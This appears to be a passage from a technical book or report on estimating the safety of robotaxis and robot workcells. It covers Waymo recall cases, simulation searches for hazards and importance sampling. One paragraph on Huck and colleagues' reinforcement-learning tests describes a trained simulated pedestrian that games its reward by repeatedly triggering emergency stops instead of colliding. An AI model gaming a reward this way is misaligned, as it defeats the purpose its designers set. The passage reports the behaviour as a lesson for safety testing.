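If injuries are too rare to count, engineers can count something more common. In a robot cell, the obvious choices are near misses, when the arm comes too close to a person without touching them, and protective stops, when the controller halts the arm because someone has come too close. According to a long-standing idea in workplace safety, the ratio of minor incidents to serious injuries is roughly stable, so a drop in minor incidents predicts a drop in serious injuries.

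Waymo's figures allow a partial test of that idea, with minor injuries in place of near misses. The human benchmark has about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes predicts about ten serious crashes. There were three, a ratio of about 61 to 1. Because the count is so small, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 21 to 1 to about 300 to 1, but even the low end is above the human figure.

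The likely reason is that Waymo's cars crash in different ways from human drivers. Front-to-rear collisions, which tend to be less severe, make up almost half of their injury crashes, compared with a sixth in the human benchmark. The ratio therefore overestimated the harm in this case, but it could underestimate the harm from a machine whose designers had eliminated mostly minor collisions. A ratio measured on people or an older machine isn't reliable for a new one without evidence that the two fail in similar ways.

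For robot cells, that evidence would be slow to collect. The thousand cells in the earlier calculation, each running 4,000 hours a year with one dangerous failure per million hours, would have about four such failures a year in total. Even if every failure injured someone, 996 or more of the cells would have no injury to compare with their stop counts, and the analyst could not tell whether cells with more stops were more dangerous.

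When the network overlooks a hand, it doesn't trigger a stop, so the miss doesn't appear in the stop records. A separate laser scanner can partly fill this gap. If it logs every approach within stopping distance, engineers can count how often the network missed one, which is direct evidence about a specific fault. This count isn't an injury rate, because most missed hands will be out of the arm's path.

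Incidents without injuries are more useful as warnings than for predicting injuries. A single near miss can reveal a fault that might take years to show up in injury rates. Waymo's record since autumn 2025 includes several such incidents, and they show how hard it is to tell whether a repair has worked.

### School buses

US traffic law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for such a bus, then drove on before the arm had retracted. Waymo noticed the event through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known instance of a new fault.

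The company explained the fault in its recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that stops them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the older feature, which had been harmless before the update, then moved the car forward.

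Waymo decided on a repair on 30 October and installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. In its filing, Waymo says it did so after "successful validation" but does not describe the validation, which may have used a simulator, a closed track, supervised driving or some combination.

The violations continued, and by early December the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the district complained that five of them came after Waymo had assured it that software updates would fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when buses load and unload. Waymo declined, saying that its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). More incidents followed in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, the second involving a bus on a route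 for children with special needs. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, is examining them and has not yet determined a probable cause.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a review of whether the repair had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the repair. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

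That reply deserves some weight. Waymo links 12 citations to the original fault, all issued in the seven weeks from 25 September to 14 November 2025. At that rate it would have received about 30 more during the school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026, excluding the summer holidays. If police were watching as closely as before, the absence of any would be strong evidence of improvement. But a citation requires somebody to see the violation and act on it, and the event of 22 September led to none. The reply is also compatible with NHTSA's finding, since the later incidents may have occurred before April. In that case the November 2025 repair was inadequate and some later change worked. Waymo has not said what that change was or how it tested it.

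### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted its freeway driving, made what it calls operational mitigations, and resumed. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

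In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade described a ride that May in which the car sped up as it passed construction signs and flashing lights, with police following. He recalled telling his fiancée, "We're dead." The car eventually left the freeway for a residential street.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The company says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software either failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The repair improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the car slow down when it detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and give remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

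Waymo installed the new software from 16 to 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July. In its recall report, the company describes what the software does and when the cars received it, but does not describe any test, simulated or physical.

Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to recall documents summarised in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Rivers also reports that a day after three cars entered an active construction zone, another tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It called them an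 "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents had come after corrective action for similar ones in May. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these autumn incidents. On 19 November it filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes and said it was still working on the remedy. In the meantime, it is keeping the cars off freeways.

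The public record doesn't show whether a simulator gave false confidence in the June repair. Waymo may have simulated closed lanes badly, simulated them well but left out the arrangements its cars met in October, or relied on other tests. It says it evaluates every candidate release by several methods against acceptance criteria, without specifying which methods it applied to construction zones or what the results were.

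### A police officer's hand signal

The other recall that Waymo filed on 19 November followed a collision. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-news report that draws on the filing, gives the most detailed account. On 8 May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and one signalled a Waymo car to stop. The car stopped, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

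*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, confirms that the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. The car should have kept following the instruction after losing sight of the officer. A test with recorded images of hand signals could have confirmed that the car recognised them without checking whether it kept following one. The fault would appear only in a test that continued after the officer disappeared from view.

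Waymo started distributing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November. Neither report describes how the company tested the update or mentions a later crash of the same type. Waymo announced the recall only two weeks after it finished distributing the update, so the absence of another crash was not yet evidence that the update worked.

### A low average can contain a recurring failure

Waymo's 95% reduction and the California ban can both rest on accurate observations, partly because they concern different roads. The human benchmark covers surface streets, which Waymo says it focuses on because it has few freeway miles. The reduction is therefore weak evidence about freeways and no evidence about closed freeway lanes.

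School buses stop on surface streets, so the explanation there has to be different. An illegal pass that hurts nobody doesn't add to an injury count, and school bus encounters are a small part of all driving. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that its cars safely handle thousands of these encounters a week. If that means 2,000, and the 25 violations recorded in Austin and Atlanta by December 2025 were spread over ten weeks, the cars committed a violation in about one encounter in 800. Even then, someone would be hurt only if a child were in the car's path and the car's collision avoidance failed.

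A fleet average can also hide a severe hazard, as it did for the robot cells under skylights. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves some unusual situation in which Waymo's cars have serious-injury crashes at 100 times the average human rate. At that rate, 21 per million miles, the roughly 27,000 such miles in a record of 271.3 million would produce an expected 0.57 crashes. There is a 57% chance that the record would contain no such crashes. Adding 0.57 to the three crashes that did occur would still leave the fleet 94% below the human benchmark.

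A fault may also be repaired before it shows up in crash counts. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus inquiry in October 2025, it said Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The software release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about nine weeks, or about 18 million miles. At Waymo's overall rate, the expected number of serious crashes over that distance is about 0.2. Even if the fault had doubled that rate, there would have been about a two in three chance of seeing no serious crashes before the repair. The overall rate is an average over 271.3 million miles, most of them driven by other versions of the software.

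An injury rate and a list of specific failures inform different decisions. A city assessing whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall should look at the rate. A regulator deciding whether the cars may drive through roadworks needs to know how many times they encountered a closure and how many of those times they drove into it.

### What it takes to learn from operation

Production measurement can yield little when nobody publishes the right denominator. Waymo lists the times its cars entered construction zones, but the June recall report gives no count of the closures they handled correctly. For school buses, the only count given is "thousands". Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall, but the company did not include those rates in its report. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether its cars were better or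 worse than human drivers at this task.

Recording exposure by situation is harder than recording miles. An odometer works regardless of what the software detects, but counting construction zones depends on recognising them, and the fault behind the freeway recall was partly a failure to do so. If the cars compile the count themselves, any closures they miss will be left out of both the denominator and the list of errors, unless someone checks the count against the highway authority's schedule of works.

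Deployment records also require people to be exposed to the system first. The student who was crossing when a Waymo car pulled away from a school bus in Austin had not agreed to take part in a test, and neither had the construction crews. A developer can reduce this exposure by starting with a few vehicles or cells, but rare faults take longer to appear in a smaller trial.

Delay is another drawback. Six months passed between the hand-signal crash and the completed update. The school-bus repair took only eight weeks from the first known event to the last installation, but NHTSA announced its review of the repair almost a year after Waymo installed it. The developer keeps changing the software in the meantime, so the cars may be running different software by the time anyone establishes that a repair failed.

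Waymo also sees the evidence before anyone else does, because it owns the cars, the sensors and the recordings. It publishes crash comparisons voluntarily. NHTSA requires crash reports, but that requirement doesn't cover a car that drives past a school bus without hitting anything. The agency opened its 2025 inquiry after a media report of one such incident in Georgia. By then, Waymo's own monitoring had already detected the event of 22 September.

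## Simulated tests of workplaces shared by people and robots

Simulated collisions between a robot arm and a worker hurt no one, so engineers can search for dangerous situations instead of waiting for one to appear in production records. Several research groups have done this with search algorithms, which run the simulator repeatedly and use the result of each run to choose the next.

### Turning a hazard into a search

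Adigun and colleagues set out a procedure for the sorting cell in Bolzano. It follows the three steps of ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing the risks of machinery: identify the hazards, evaluate the risks, and reduce them.

Engineers first choose a situation and a harmful event that could occur in it. In the sorting cell, the situation is close collaboration, with the operator's hands over the belt, and the event is "insufficient distance". They then write the event as a condition on quantities the simulator can measure, so that software can check whether the event occurred in a run.

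Next they list the features that may vary between runs, such as light level, belt speed, background colour and camera position. Testers of neural networks often alter the pixels of an image directly, but many of the results could never occur in a workplace. If the tester lowers the light level instead, the simulator renders a darker room, which a real camera might well capture. An engineer can also fix a dark room more easily than a troublesome pattern of pixels.

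Even ten features with ten values each give ten billion combinations, too many to try. The search algorithm therefore uses a score from each run, such as the smallest distance between the person and the arm, to steer later runs towards violations.

Finally, the engineers label each run as compliant or non-compliant and fit a decision tree, which separates the two groups using a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Any path through the tree that ends mostly in non-compliant runs is a readable rule. The engineers can then change the workplace so that the conditions in the rule don't arise, or retrain the network on examples that match it.

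### How far apart the person and the arm must be

The condition for "insufficient distance" comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. It defines a protective separation distance, the gap at which the robot must begin to react if it is to stop before the person reaches it. For constant speeds, the distance is

$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + B + M.$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. $T_r$ is the time the system takes to react, $T_s$ is the time the robot then takes to stop, and $B$ is the distance it covers while braking. $M$ is the total safety margin, which allows for errors in the measured positions and for how far a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it.

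Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the approach speed assumed in ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards. The arm moves towards them at 0.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3, covering 0.08 metres as it brakes. The margins add up to 0.10 metres. The person covers 0.64 metres before the arm stops, and the arm covers 0.05 metres before it begins to brake, so

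$$S = 0.64 + 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.87 \text{ metres}.$$

Suppose the real camera takes a further 0.1 seconds to deliver its image, and the simulator leaves out this delay. In that time the person moves another 0.16 metres and the arm another 0.05, so the true distance is 1.08 metres. The simulator understates it by 0.21 metres, which is twice the whole margin. If the real arm begins to react at 0.87 metres, the person can touch it before it has stopped, although the simulated run shows a safe stop.

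Every run in that simulator contains the mistake, so no amount of searching there would reveal it. An engineer who timed the real camera with a stopwatch would find it quickly.

### Violations in the sorting cell

The search of the simulated sorting cell found a violation when the belt speed rose from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second. The objects and the arm moved faster, which enlarged the safety zone around the arm. The arm was also no longer synchronised with the objects, and the last one dropped off the end of the belt. At that moment the operator's left hand was very close to the arm and partly hidden from the camera. Tests on fixed images could not have revealed this effect of the belt speed.

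According to the decision tree, a violation was very likely when illuminance was below 100, which Adigun and colleagues describe as very dark. Above 100, violations were likely only for particular combinations of features. They suggest better lighting for the first case and retraining the network for the second. But they don't report how many runs the tree was based on or any test of the rule in the real cell, so the threshold of 100 so far describes only the rendered scene.

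### Simulated workers that provoke accidents

Designers can choose the lighting and the speed of the belt, but they have less control over the worker. In *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology therefore let a search algorithm control a simulated worker in a model of a robot cell protected by fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain. Every 0.2 seconds the worker performed one of 30 combinations of walking and bending, with eight such moves per run.

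Monte Carlo tree search selected the moves. It builds a branching record of the sequences it has tried, returning more often to branches with high scores but still sampling new ones. The score rose when the robot was moving fast and the worker was close.

To test the method, Huck and colleagues planted three flaws in the cell. They narrowed the scanner's zone, moved the robot so that its elbow stuck out into a maintenance bay, and removed part of a fence. They ran ten searches of up to 200 sequences for each flaw. Two versions of the tree search succeeded in 28 and 29 of the 30 searches, while choosing moves at random succeeded in 14.

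*Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) describes a later, larger test in six simulated workplaces, designed by people who had not helped to develop the method. A contact now counted as unsafe only if its estimated force exceeded the ISO/TS 15066 limit for the affected part of the body. The simulator also checked whether the worker's arm could reach the robot around or behind a barrier. With 36 possible moves at each of eight steps, there were about 2.8 trillion sequences, and each search could try 320 of them.

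| Planted flaw | Average sequences needed, tree search | Average sequences needed, random search | Missed by tree search, of 10 | Missed by random search, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening in a barrier is too close to the robot's path | 16 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor mat leaves the sides of the cell uncovered | 132 | 203 | 1 | 4 |
| Speed limit is safe for the arms and body but not the head | 83 | 116 | 0 | 1 |
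| Robot protrudes too close to a light curtain to stop in time | 15 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Scanner stops one robot while its neighbour keeps moving | 69 | 174 | 0 | 2 |
| Speed limit ignores the weight of the workpiece | 25 | 71 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, the tree search missed the flaw in one of 60 searches and random search in seven. The tree search was also faster on average in all six workplaces, although some of the differences could be luck. In the head-collision workplace, for example, the gap of 33 sequences is smaller than its standard error of about 39.

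In its single miss, the tree search found a way to reach around the fence and touch the robot, but too gently to count as unsafe. Even this contact scored fairly high, so the search kept returning to it and never found the harder collision nearby. Random search can't get stuck this way.

### Mistakes in a work routine

The movements in those tests are crude, and few real workers zigzag towards a robot. In *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) looked instead at mistakes in a work routine. In their example, a worker carries parts from a storage station to a robot, and a driverless cart takes the finished parts away. The routine has six steps drawn from four actions, which gives 4,096 possible sequences. Most are impossible, since a worker can't put down a part they haven't picked up, and removing these left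 266.

The search began with the sequences of steps closest to the correct routine, counting each omitted, added, replaced or swapped step as one mistake. It then took the riskiest sequences and varied the worker's walking speed and where the worker placed the part, to see whether a small change would make them riskier.

With 500 simulated runs, this method found 34 hazardous orders on average, compared with 26.7 for random search. With 300 runs it had no advantage, finding 16.9 while random search found 17.2. A variant that chose orders for the second stage by a weighted lottery did worse than random search at both numbers of runs, because it used runs on orders that were unlikely to become dangerous.

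### Combining an abstract model with a simulator

Search algorithms find dangerous sequences by trial and error. In *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*, Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) instead calculated which sequences might be dangerous, then simulated only those. The first layer of their method is an abstract model of events such as "worker presses start" and "worker enters the robot's area". An algorithm uses this model to derive the sequences that end with the robot running while the worker is in its area.

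The abstract model contains no durations, so it includes sequences that are harmless in practice because the robot stops quickly enough. The second layer, the simulator, filters out these sequences. Huck and colleagues gave the simulator only the worker's actions, so whether the robot stopped in time depended on its simulated sensors and brakes.

In the first of Huck and colleagues' two workplaces, the abstract model yielded 22 sequences of at most ten events. In one, the worker starts the robot in a mode that overrides the safety stop, fetches a part and puts it down in front of the running robot. Huck and colleagues deliberately added the override button for the test and acknowledge that a real system would be unlikely to have one. In both workplaces, the two-layer method found more unsafe sequences within 500 simulated runs than either tree search or random search.

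In the second, more complicated workplace, the abstract model and the simulator both classed 44 sequences as unsafe. The abstract model also flagged 39 that were harmless in the simulator and missed 11 that were hazardous there. In some of the missed sequences, the worker was bending over the workpiece and pressed the start button with an elbow, and the robot then struck the worker's head. The abstract model was too coarse to represent this kind of accidental press.

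The abstract model missed a fifth of the known hazards (11 of 55) when measured against the simulator. Huck and colleagues note that similar disagreements can arise between a simulator and the real workplace, but they did not measure how many.

### When a guided search helps

Guidance made no difference in *SASSI*, where Lesage and Alexander (2021) simulated a welding cell in which an operator leaves metal parts on a bench and an arm carries them to a spot welder. They based it on a caged industrial cell but replaced the cage with a sensor that stops the arm when someone enters. Their software checked for five situations from a written safety analysis, including a collision and the arm moving while something obstructs the cell.

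Random search and five guided methods had 1,000 runs each, and every method produced all five situations. Random search covered 54.8% of the pairwise combinations of the underlying conditions, such as a fast arm with a person nearby, and the guided methods covered between 54.1% and 55.0%.

Lesage and Alexander attribute this partly to their simple, hazard-prone setup. Only one of the six methods produced any run that was free of all five situations, so there was little for guidance to improve. The two-layer study is consistent with this explanation, since tree search beat random search in the workplace where unsafe sequences were rare but did worse where they were common.

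The SASSI runs still showed that the arm could reach outside its cell and hit the operator. Some hazards also occurred without any of the unsafe actions listed in the written analysis happening first, which showed that the analysis had gaps.

How well guided search works depends on whether its score reflects the failures engineers care about, as well as on how rare those failures are. Humeniuk, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024), in *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators*, tested two simulated cells in which an arm moves boxes onto a pallet with no person present. Their guided search varied the lighting and the positions of the boxes, and scored each scene by how badly the neural network misjudged where the boxes were. In the first cell, which had a suction gripper, guided search found 794 failures and random search found 532. But of the failures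 that occurred even though the network had located the boxes correctly, guided search found 12 and random search found 22. In the second cell, where most failures were of this kind, guided search found 34 failures in total and random search found 27.

A badly chosen score can also reward the wrong behaviour. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, trained a simulated pedestrian to collide with a mobile robot that delivers parts in a factory. At first the pedestrian earned points for every moment of risk. It learned to earn many points without a collision by stepping in front of the robot, triggering an emergency stop, stepping away so that the robot started again, and repeating this until time ran out. When Huck and colleagues rewarded only the single riskiest moment of each run, the behaviour disappeared.

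The trained pedestrian usually caused more collisions than one that moved at random, but they were often of the same types. An engineer looking for faults to repair learns little more from a hundred collisions of one type than from a few. Huck and colleagues sorted the collisions into nine types by direction, speed and the state of the robot's controls. Across nine test situations, the better version of the training found more types than random movement in four, fewer in one and the same number in four.

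### What a violation proves

A successful search finds one set of disturbances $x$ for which the simulated course of events $f(x)$ breaks the safety condition. This proves only that the violation exists in the model. Huck and colleagues leave it to a person who replays the recorded sequence to judge whether it could also occur in the workplace.

Some violations turn out to be false alarms on that inspection. In the study of six workplaces, Huck and colleagues estimated the force of a collision from the robot's speed but ignored its direction, so a robot moving away from the worker could count as dangerous. In the welding cell, Lesage and Alexander recorded a collision even when the operator touched a stationary arm. Both choices err on the side of reporting too many hazards rather than missing real ones.

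A confirmed violation can be enough to justify a repair. If a worker can walk around the sensor mat and reach the robot, the mat is too narrow, and the engineer can widen it without knowing how often workers would walk around it.

### Why the share of violations is not an accident rate

In the study of work routines, the best search found hazards in 34 of the 266 feasible orders, or about 13%. This figure does not measure the share of real work cycles that are dangerous, because the 266 orders are not equally common and workers presumably follow the correct one nearly all the time. The count also depends on the search method, since random search found 26.7 hazardous orders in the same workplace with the same budget.

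Search algorithms distort, by design, how often events occur in simulated tests. The algorithm that Huck and colleagues adapted in 2020 originally gave probable actions a higher score. They removed that part of the score to find hazards regardless of their probability.

Suppose an operator reaches under the robot's arm in one work cycle out of 10,000, and that this always leads to contact and nothing else does. The true rate is one contact per 10,000 cycles. A search algorithm that finds this reach and keeps repeating it might record contact in 6,000 of 10,000 simulated runs, and a better algorithm would record even more for the same cell.

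The same objection applies to one step of the procedure for the sorting cell. Adigun and colleagues propose estimating the likelihood of a violation from the test runs and entering it in the risk model. If a search chose those runs, the estimate applies to the conditions the search tried. It would apply to the factory only if dark rooms and fast belts were about as common in the runs as in the factory, or if the engineers corrected for the difference.

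### Why an empty search is weak evidence

All of these methods look for counterexamples, and Huck and colleagues state that theirs cannot guarantee safety. A search that finds no violations is more reassuring the more likely it was to find an existing flaw. The planted flaws give a rough estimate of that likelihood. In the 2020 study, random search missed the flaw in 16 of 30 attempts, and the better tree search missed it in one of 30.

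Suppose an engineer believes there is a 50% chance that a cell contains a flaw like those. By Bayes' theorem, one random search that finds nothing lowers this to about 35%, while one tree search that finds nothing lowers it to about 3%. A random search with a 30% chance of finding a flaw has only a 2.8% chance of missing it ten times in a row, so an engineer with cheap computing may be able to repeat random searches instead of using a more sophisticated algorithm.

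But these figures apply only to flaws that the simulator can represent. The worker in the study of routines always followed the modelled walking path, so a hazard that arises only on a detour could not appear in any run. More searching does not change the engineer's 50% for such a hazard. Planted flaws are also likely to be easier to find than unplanted ones, because someone had to think of them and build them into the model.

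### Checks on real robots

None of these studies reports repeating a simulated violation on a physical robot. The mobile robot study came closest on the software side. Huck and colleagues connected a real controller's code to the simulator, so any bug in that code would also exist in the real controller. They simulated the robot's movements, its laser scanner and the pedestrian.

Humeniuk and colleagues retrained their neural network on images from the failed simulated runs. When they repeated those runs, more than 99% of the failures were gone, but this is little evidence about new scenes, since the network had just learned from the old ones. Their test of the retrained network on photographs of real scenes is better evidence. On a standard score for locating objects, where 1 is perfect, the network reached 0.91 for the first cell and 0.82 for the second without having trained on any real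 images, compared with 0.80 and 0.75 for a network trained only on real images. This result supports using simulation to train a network, but it does not establish that any particular simulated failure would have happened on the real arm.

More recently, Peng and colleagues did compare simulated and physical arms, but no person took part in their tasks. A first check for the sorting cell would need little equipment, because the cell already exists. The engineers could dim the lights below 100 lux, lay a dummy hand on the belt and see whether the arm still brakes.

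## Estimating accident rates from simulated runs

Engineers can calculate an accident rate from deliberately dangerous runs if they know how much more likely they made each one, but the share of violations in a guided search is not itself an accident rate.

### Why plain random simulation is slow

The direct method is to draw every disturbance at its real frequency, run the simulator $n$ times and divide the failures by the runs. If the probability of failure is $p$, the standard error of the result, as a fraction of $p$, is

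$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\,n}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{p\,n}}.$$

The expected number of failures is $pn$, so precision depends on how many failures the engineers see, as with road deaths. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If the arm touches the operator in one work cycle out of a million, 100 failures take about 100 million runs. At one second of computing per run, that is more than three years on one computer, or 28 hours on a thousand. The engineers have to start again whenever they change the software.

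### Drawing dangerous situations more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs. Let $P(x)$ be the real probability of a sequence of disturbances $x$, and let $q(x)$ be its probability in the test. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the failure probability unchanged:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbb{1}\{f(x)\notin\psi\} = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}\{f(x)\notin\psi\}.$$

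The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from $q$, where each failure counts as the run's weight, $P(x)/q(x)$, instead of 1. A run that the engineers made a thousand times more likely has a weight of one thousandth.

Suppose the operator reaches under the arm in one cycle out of 10,000 and, in one out of 100 of those reaches, wears a glove that the network can't recognise. Contact happens when both occur together, so the true rate is one per million cycles. The engineers now make the simulated operator reach in every run and wear the glove in one run out of ten. Each contact has the weight

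$$\frac{1/10{,}000}{1} \times \frac{1/100}{1/10} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

In 900 runs, we should expect about 90 contacts. Adding up their weights and dividing by 900 gives the correct rate, one per million. Because contacts occur in 10% of runs and all have the same weight, the relative standard error is $\sqrt{0.9/(0.1\,n)} = 3/\sqrt{n}$, which is 10% when $n = 900$. Plain random simulation needs 100 million runs for the same precision.

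In a less ideal case, just as many contacts happen without a reach under the arm, because the operator grabs for a falling object, and the true rate is two per million. The operator in the test reaches under the arm in every run, so $q(x)$ is zero for these other contacts, and the estimate stays at one per million however long the test runs. Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if $q(x)$ is above zero wherever a real failure is possible.

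The engineers could meet that condition by drawing half of the runs at their natural frequencies, but a test of 900 runs would have only about one chance in 2,200 of including a grab that ends in contact. Almost every such test would give an estimate of about one per million, with a misleadingly small standard error, because the software calculates the error only from failures that occurred in the test. In the rare test that included such a grab, the contact would have a weight of 2 and raise the estimate to more than a thousand times the true rate. Correcting this would take millions of runs.

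### When the assumed probabilities are wrong

The weights also depend on $P(x)$, which someone has to supply. Suppose the operator really reaches under the arm once in 10,000 cycles, but the engineers believe it is once in 100,000. Every weight is then ten times too small, and so is the estimate. For the original example, in which the true rate is 1 contact per million cycles, the results would be:

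| Simulated runs | Typical estimate, per million cycles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| 90,000 | 0.1 | 0.098 to 0.102 |
| 9 million | 0.1 | 0.0998 to 0.1002 |

The interval narrows around the wrong number. The total error has two parts:

$$\hat{p}_n - p_{\text{real}} = (\hat{p}_n - p_{\text{sim}}) + (p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}}).$$

Here $\hat{p}_n$ is the estimate after $n$ runs, and $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the rate that infinitely many runs of the same simulator would give under the same assumptions. The first bracket is the sampling error, which shrinks as $n$ grows. The second is the model error, which doesn't depend on $n$. Importance sampling does not cause the model error in this example, because plain random simulation under the same wrong assumption would also make the operator reach too seldom, and its estimate would converge to the same 0.1.

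Engineers can estimate the sampling error by repeating the test with new random numbers and measuring how much the results vary. The model error is the same in every repetition, so to gauge it they can vary the assumptions instead. If they know only that operators reach once every 3,000 to 30,000 cycles, the contact rate could be anywhere from 0.33 to 3.3 per million cycles, and a sampling error of 10% hardly matters.

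They can narrow that range by watching real operators. At one cycle every ten seconds, a cell running 4,000 hours a year completes a million cycles in about eight months, and a camera would record around 100 reaches in that time. Recording 100 contacts would take a hundred times as long, and the contacts would injure people. The main attraction of the method for a robot cell is that the engineers need real data on the behaviour that leads to an accident, which is much more common than the accident. But they also need to know whether operators in thick gloves reach as often as everyone else, since multiplying the two frequencies assumes that they do. Errors in $f$, such as those caused by a simulated arm that brakes faster than the real one, have to be measured separately.

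### Learning which moments matter

Choosing $q$ by hand is feasible for one reach and one glove. In traffic, every nearby car can change speed or lane several times a second, and a crash may depend on what two or three of them do. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose $q$. The simulated cars mostly follow a statistical model of ordinary traffic, built from recorded driving. At selected moments, the network makes a particular car more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the vehicle under test. The software tracks these changes in probability and weights each crash to correct for them.

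The network learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving rewards that depend on the outcome. Crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that nearly all the training data contain no information about what causes them. The "dense" version removes those data. For each moment, Feng and colleagues calculate an approximate bound on the chance of a crash within a short period, for example the next second. They discard the moments that are not critical by this measure and join the rest. In one of their examples, a car cuts in and forces the test vehicle to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changes lanes and causes a crash. The method skips the 28 uneventful time steps in between, so the network can connect the crash with the first manoeuvre.

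In a preliminary experiment, the network's only task was to cause crashes. It learned to raise the crash rate after the uncritical moments, 99.3% of the time steps, were removed from its training data. An otherwise identical network trained on all the data made no progress. To estimate a crash rate, Feng and colleagues penalised the network for crashes with large weights, which make an estimate unstable, rather than training it to cause as many crashes as possible.

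They then counted how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

| Setting | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
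| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The first row shows how unequal weights increase the number of tests needed. With trained traffic, 3.2 tests in every 1,000 ended in a crash, compared with 1.6 in every ten million with ordinary traffic. If all the crashes had had the same weight, about 9,400 tests with trained traffic would have been enough. Because the weights varied, it took almost ten times as many, which is still far fewer than the 190 million needed with ordinary traffic.

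On the tracks, Feng and colleagues drove a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car and the road were real, but the other traffic existed only in a simulator synchronised with the car's movements, so every crash was with a virtual vehicle. The 25 million and 21 million tests in the comparison must have been calculated, because nobody could have driven that many. To reach the stated precision in 156 tests, at least 25 or so must have ended in a crash, and a type of crash that the trained traffic seldom produced could easily be missing from so few tests.

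Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, which they define as having the same expected value as estimates from their own model of ordinary traffic. On the two-lane highway, the weighted rates for each type of crash agreed with those from 234 million ordinary simulated tests. They also rejected a training method in which the network learned from the traffic it was currently generating, after finding that it gave crash rates that were too low. These checks concern sampling error. Applying the results to real traffic relies on the argument that a model built from recorded driving represents real driving. The model varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather. If real drivers cut in more often than the simulated ones, the estimated crash rate for the car on the track will be too low, as it would be after 25 million ordinary tests.

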